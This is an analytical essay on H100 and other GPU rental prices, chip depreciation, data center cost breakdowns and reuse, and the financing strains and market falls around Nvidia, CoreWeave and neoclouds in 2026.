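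Ornn, a trading platform for computing power that benefits from interest in these prices, put the H100 rental price at $3.28 on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). In mid-October, an index of completed rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*). Those two measures use different data and cover different dates, but the gap of almost 80 cents shows the risk of combining figures from different indexes.

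CoreWeave reported the sharpest rise. Intrator told investors that prices for its A100 and H100 families had risen 30 to 50% in the third quarter of 2026. The A100 is especially relevant to how long GPUs keep their value because Nvidia launched it in 2020. But CoreWeave has an interest in high prices, since it rents out these chips and borrows against them, and a quarterly change in the prices it charges is weak evidence of the average rent on contracts it signed earlier.

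Ornn's September prices suggest Cahn was roughly right about the relative price of older chips. The H100 rented for 49% as much as the newer B200, which rented for $6.75. If the B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, as Cahn assumed for the related B100, the H100 should have rented for 40% as much. It was therefore a little expensive for the work it does. The H100's rent held up because newer chips were also expensive to rent.

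### Why rents rose

Demand grew very quickly, which SemiAnalysis attributes to AI agents that work through long tasks, image and video generation, and wider use of open models. Anthropic's run-rate revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion by April 2026. In the same period, AI companies renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none available.

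Supply could not keep up with demand, and by April customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. The contract prices of two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters. This weakened Cahn's argument because new chips were scarce and a new server cost more for the work it could do.

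Some of the demand for old chips would exist without a shortage. SemiAnalysis says the H100 can still offer the best value for training some models, even though newer systems are better at running the largest ones. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips also turned to the H100, and in September this was given as the apparent reason for the rise on Ornn.

A third explanation is tighter credit. According to Sing Tao Daily, the financial website ZeroHedge suggested that part of the rise occurred because lenders were advancing a smaller share of a chip's value, so companies that would have bought chips had to rent them.

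There is good evidence that lenders became more cautious. According to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (October 1, 2026), banks and investors valued Nvidia's chips and the infrastructure around them at less than Nvidia did. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* describes growing skepticism among investors after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Later in October, in a post quoted in Feeley's *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026), Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. Musk was also promoting SpaceX, which had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs. In November, CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026).

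There is much less evidence that tighter credit raises rents. One-year prices began climbing in January 2026, months before these reports, so a credit squeeze in the autumn can't explain the original rise, though it could have added to the later one. Renting a chip instead of buying it doesn't change how many chips exist, so tighter credit raises rents only if it also means fewer chips go into service or more go to companies that keep them for their own use.

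### Resale prices and loans

Rent and resale value can move in different directions. A buyer pays for all the future rent from a chip, so an H100 with two useful years left may sell for less than it did with four, even if the hourly rent has gone up. Rental indexes are therefore a poor guide to what an owner could get for used chips.

Used clusters are also hard to value. McNulty argues that a cluster's worth depends on how its operators have set it up, how well it is running, and whether the team that knows its quirks is still there. A lender can't easily see any of this from outside. The contract for a $5 billion debt deal at Musk's xAI reflects this problem. If xAI defaults, its lenders can take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered the loan. Those companies would probably be in trouble then too, so the rents of late 2026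 are a poor guide to what the lenders would collect.

Feeley argues that GPUs lose value faster than their owners pay off the loans against them. He cites a 57% fall in the SemiAnalysis composite through October 2025, when one-year contract prices reached their low. An owner who signed a new contract in 2026 would have earned more from the same chip than a year earlier. Feeley's concern still applies to a loan that depends on rents staying at their current level.

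Neoclouds can absorb only a small fall in GPU values. Depreciation takes about half of their revenue and interest another 20%, according to a research note described in CFi.CN's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026). By the note's calculation, a typical project earns less than its cost of capital if its GPUs last less than five years. GPUs rented on small, short-term contracts no longer cover their costs if prices drop by more than 15%, and the one-year H100 rental price fell by more than that between early and mid-2024.

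### Pricing power and idle chips

SemiAnalysis describes the market before late 2025 in terms close to Cahn's. Neoclouds had plenty of spare GPUs and cut prices to keep them in use before the next generation arrived. Then demand jumped, and SemiAnalysis says GPUs were very hard to find in early 2026. Owners could ask for more money up front, hold out for longer contracts and choose among customers.

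Cahn also compared GPU owners to airlines, which can charge a lot for the last few seats and still lose money in a year when too many planes are flying. A railroad with the only track between two cities can keep its prices up even when its trains are half empty. GPU owners have been able to raise prices in a shortage, as sellers of oil or wheat can, but they could not hold prices up in 2024 and 2025, when there were chips to spare.

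Gavin Baker's remark that "there are no dark GPUs" fits the market of 2026. He contrasts GPUs with fiber at the peak of the telecom boom, when he says 97% of the fiber laid in the United States was unlit. Even in a glut, though, most GPUs might stay in use while their owners lost money on them. Spare fiber could sit unused for years, but an idle GPU loses value every month, which pushes its owner to rent it out cheaply.

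A rented GPU may not be doing much useful work, either. In early 2026 customers held on to on-demand chips because they feared they wouldn't get them back, and some sublet parts of their clusters. When asked about an AI bubble, Anjney Midha, founder of the investment firm AMP, said the bubble was in wasted GPUs.

In a16z's published conversation, Baker also argues that the biggest GPU buyers' return on invested capital has risen by about ten percentage points since they increased spending. This is more direct evidence about profit, though the returns depend partly on how many years the companies depreciate their GPUs over, which Burry disputes. The buyers are also hyperscalers, whose returns include large businesses outside AI, while a neocloud has no advertising or software income to raise its average.

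Cahn predicted another shortage and said the B100 would set off a "final surge" in demand for Nvidia's chips. He was right about the shortage and the surge, but nothing suggests that the surge was the final one. Demand for the H100 was still strengthening in late 2025, when most of the industry had expected newer chips to push its price down.

His forecast for the H100's value can't be judged until mid-2027 at the earliest. Some owners have contracts through 2028, which protect them as long as their customers can pay. For other owners, the outcome depends mainly on whether new chips become easy to get. If they do, the H100 will again have to compete on the cost of computing, by then against more than one newer generation.

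## What an AI spending bust would leave

Some critics of AI spending go further than Cahn and suggest that a bust would leave little of lasting use. The economist David McWilliams came close to this when he called AI hardware "digital lettuce" that is "going to go off now" and said that a GPU bought today would be outdated next year (Tangermann 2025, *Top Economist Warns That AI Data Center Investments Are “Digital Lettuce”*). But he was talking about what investors own, and he expected the US economy to survive a crash largely unscathed and to remain the center of innovation.

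Taken literally, Cahn's claim that nothing useful would remain doesn't fit the rental market, where the four-year-old H100 was still in demand in late 2026. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026), a post by the technologist David Rosenthal on DSHR's Blog, quotes Michael Burry's objection to this kind of evidence: airlines keep old planes for the Thanksgiving rush but make very little money on them. That is a good argument about what old chips are worth to their owners, but it does little to support Cahn's claim, because the old planes still carry passengers.

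Other writers expect something like the telecom bust. In *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, Minevich (2026) points out that the internet outlived many of the companies that financed it, and predicts a wave of distressed and underused data center projects between 2028 and 2031. In *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, Parekh (2026) thinks the build-out will continue, but more slowly. Both replies concern the industry as a whole, but how much a bust would leave behind depends on what the money has bought.

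### What $100 billion buys, and how long it lasts

Cahn's multiplier assumes that GPUs are half the cost, but computing equipment as a whole has a larger share in breakdowns of capital cost alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a typical AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion (68%) for computing hardware. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* splits about $716 billion of capex into $430 billion for computing hardware (roughly 60%), $72 billion for networking (10%) and $214 billion for physical infrastructure (30%). Cahn may still be right that GPUs alone are about half the cost, but much of the other half goes to servers, memory and switches, which owners also replace every few years.

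Electrical systems account for 40 to 45% of the physical 30%, cooling for 20%, the building shell and land for 17 to 21%, and interior fit-out for most of the rest, according to *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, a compilation of industry estimates. These figures are for a standard data center. Power and cooling systems cost more in an AI data center.

The table applies these shares to $100 billion of spending. It extends Morgan Stanley's six years for GPUs to all computing equipment, and its 15 years for buildings to cooling and fit-out. The longer lives for power equipment and for the shell and land are assumptions, and generous ones. If a part costs C and lasts L years, the unused portion of its life after t years is worth

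C × (1 − t ÷ L)

at its original cost.

| Part | Cost | Assumed life | Left after 5 years | Left after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $60B | 6 years | $10B | $0 |
| Networking | $10B | 6 years | $2B | $0 |
| Power equipment | $12B | 25 years | $10B | $5B |
| Cooling | $6B | 15 years | $4B | $0 |
| Shell and land | $6B | 40 years | $5B | $4B |
| Fit-out | $6B | 15 years | $4B | $0 |
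| Total | $100B | | $35B | $9B |

About a third of the money is still in usable assets after five years, and less than a tenth after fifteen. The amount left after five years drops to $25 billion if owners replace AI chips every four years, which is McKinsey's assumption in MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). The amount left after fifteen years drops to zero if the whole site lasts only as long as Morgan Stanley assumes.

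Other estimates would change the totals a little. Analysys Mason (2026) puts the building at about 15% of capital cost, compared with 12% here for shell, land and fit-out. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the investment bank Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total, compared with 18% in the table. With Bernstein's figure, more of the investment would remain after fifteen years.

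None of this includes power plants and transmission lines beyond the site. McKinsey puts their cost at $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt, which would add 7 to 11% to Epoch AI's estimate of roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

### Can later chips use the buildings?

Rosenthal thinks fifteen years is too long. A building would have to house about seven generations of racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, in that time, an idea he calls "laughable". He thinks the data centers now under construction are unlikely to fit even Nvidia's next major generation. Cahn made a milder version of the point for Sequoia Capital in 2024, when he wrote that the right density of racks depends on the power efficiency of GPUs, "a moving target".

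Older data centers blow air over the chips and chill their water to about 20°C. Newer racks have liquid piped directly to the chips, and Analysys Mason reports that this coolant can arrive at 30 to 45°C. At around 40°C, a site may hardly need chillers. An old building can therefore make water cold enough for newer racks, but it lacks the pipes to carry it to them and may also lack the wiring and floor strength they need.

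An old building can be refitted with liquid cooling and denser power distribution. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost* puts the cost of adding them to a new building at $2.5 million to $5 million per megawatt, on top of a base cost of $10 million to $12 million, an increase of between a fifth and a half. If refitting an old building costs the same proportion, the $30 billion site in the example needs $6 billion to $15 billion of work. Someone who got the site for nothing would save $15 billion to $24 billion on the whole project, but would still have to buy $70 billion of new computing equipment. Refitting could well cost more, since workers have to remove the old equipment first.

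The new owner would also save time. Cahn estimated in 2024 that building a new data center delays the start of model training by 18 to 24 months. If anyone still wants to build, avoiding that delay is enough to give a building with a working grid connection some value.

Developers' 15- and 20-year leases mainly show that a tenant has agreed to pay, not that the buildings will last. According to Cahn, developers start construction only once they have a signed lease, and they set the rent to recover their investment before the lease ends. They can profit even if the building is worth little afterwards. A hyperscaler could spend the last ten years of a lease paying for space it has no use for.

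### Power, models and skills

Power equipment lasts longest in the example, but it needs a customer too. A substation near a city can serve factories and homes, but a gigawatt connection in a remote county may have no other large user, and moving the power elsewhere takes transmission lines that may not exist. New power plants are easier to reuse if they already feed the public grid than if they supply only the data center. Owners could also move and sell gas turbines, which were in short supply in early 2026, according to Rosenthal. However, a bust would put many turbines on the market at once and remove some of the most eager buyers.

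Arnold (2026) reports in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* that developers had more than 23 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction at the end of September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States. If all of that capacity needed new power, that power would cost $51 billion to $74 billion at McKinsey's prices.

A less visible legacy is the capacity to make this equipment. In 2024 Cahn described manufacturers of generators and cooling systems that hesitated to expand because they feared being left with idle factories. Technology companies persuaded them by promising in advance to buy years of output. Those factories would outlast an AI bust, and electricity companies would still need transformers.

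Bitcoin miners keep aging machines profitable for longer by shipping them, often in containers, to places with cheap electricity. Old AI chips are harder to relocate. Rosenthal had not seen this happen with Nvidia's racks, which are much more sensitive to their surroundings.

Trained models and the software around them count as a legacy. A model is a file that does not wear out, and anyone with access can copy it at almost no cost. But it goes out of date, perhaps faster than a chip, and a bankrupt company's private model may disappear from use. Methods and skills last longer because engineers take them to their next job. Cahn thought the spending would let the industry test how far larger models keep improving, and that knowledge would remain even if the companies that paid for it failed. None of this repays a lender, however. Much of it would also exist after a smaller build-out, so overbuilding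 adds only what people learned sooner because of the extra money or would never have learned without it.

### The market fall of late 2026

Nvidia's share price reached a record $243.37 in early October 2026. By the close on December 4, it was 43% below that record, according to *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) reports that revenue was still growing quickly, up 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25.

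Much of the fall coincided with trouble inside Nvidia. On November 8 its board announced an investigation after reports that a foreign-intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang, though it said it had no reason to believe any secrets had leaked. Huang resigned four days later and was back as chief executive by November 24. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company about whether advanced chips or confidential information had reached China. Nvidia's sales forecast already assumed no revenue from data center computing in China.

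The shares lost more than 29% between the end of October and November 20. Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, gained 6% in November, which suggests causes specific to Nvidia. But the neoclouds Nebius and Iren also each fell by more than 35%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, fell by more than 20%.

Nvidia's shares dropped 7.8% on December 4 amid two pieces of bad news. The company delayed a quarterly filing because of "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, according to Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had also reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

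CoreWeave's troubles started before Huang's, with its shares falling about 15.5% on October 14 and the yield on its bonds passing 15%. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Phillips and Peck (2026) found no clear trigger but noted that a high inflation figure had pushed up interest rates that morning. CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). In the third quarter it paid $846 million in interest, or 23% of its revenue, and lost $709 million, although revenue had grown 168% in a year.

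On November 25 insurance against a CoreWeave default cost a record 1,314 basis points, or 13.14% of the insured debt per year. Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, equates this with a 68% chance of default within five years. The usual conversion assumes that creditors would recover 40% of their money, which gives

1 − e^(−5 × 0.1314 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 67%

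The true probability is likely lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking on the risk. CoreWeave's Mike Intrator told staff in October that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of company.

At least 47 large data center projects in the United States were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized by 정 (2026) in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. The reasons included power, permits and money. Power and permit problems delayed some sites of Stargate, the OpenAI data center project. A $45 billion deal between Anthropic and the British company Nscale also looked uncertain, because Anthropic might be able to cancel if Nscale failed to finance its West Virginia site or missed the deadline. Worldwide, AI companies' new debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh.

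All this tests the financing of AI much more than the usefulness of what was built. Chips stayed scarce and rents stayed high, so it doesn't show what an unwanted data center is worth. The stalled projects do suggest that a bust can strand money in half-finished sites, a possibility the $100 billion example leaves out. Those sites serve no one until somebody pays to complete them.

### Who would take the losses

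In 2024 Cahn thought the big technology companies were carrying most of the risk that customers would not want the computing. They signed the long leases, and their promises to rent chips backed most of the debt that other companies raised to buy GPUs. Many lenders saw that debt as lending to Big Tech. He called the arrangement fragile because orders would drop all along the supply chain if Big Tech lost confidence.

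A loan that CoreWeave completed in December 2026 still works this way. Investors offered more than $10 billion for the $4.35 billion, six-year loan, which is secured on chips that CoreWeave is installing for Meta, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Bankers had suggested a yield of 7 to 7.5%, while CoreWeave's own 2031 bonds yielded about 18%. Faisal (2026), in *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*, attributes the low rate to Meta's strong credit. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan, and Whose Risk Under It*, reads the company's filed contracts as requiring customers to pay only if CoreWeave delivers, so a late data center could hurt the lenders.

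CoreWeave's shareholders and unsecured bondholders have no such contract, and they have taken the losses so far. The shares fell 49% between September 30 and late November. Worries also spread to stronger borrowers. On November 24 the cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose 7%, and Meta's and Amazon's rose more than 2%, according to 金融界's *AI信贷担忧升温，CoreWeave股价跌近12%* (2026).

Nvidia's position has changed the most since Cahn wrote. He described Nvidia as passing its risk on to the cloud companies by selling them as many GPUs as possible. By 2026 it had taken some of that risk back. It had agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032 and guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI, according to Minevich. If demand fell, Nvidia would both lose chip sales and owe money on its customers' data centers.

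The hyperscalers' own exposure is hard to measure. According to a comment on Rosenthal's post, the credit rating agency Moody's warned that US accounting rules let them keep tens of billions of dollars of possible data center liabilities out of their accounts. A company can sign a short lease and promise to compensate the owner if it leaves and the building has lost value. It must count the renewal only if renewal is "reasonably certain", usually taken to mean at least 70% likely. It must count the compensation only if a payout is more than 50% likely, so if the chance of renewal is 60%, it can leave out both.
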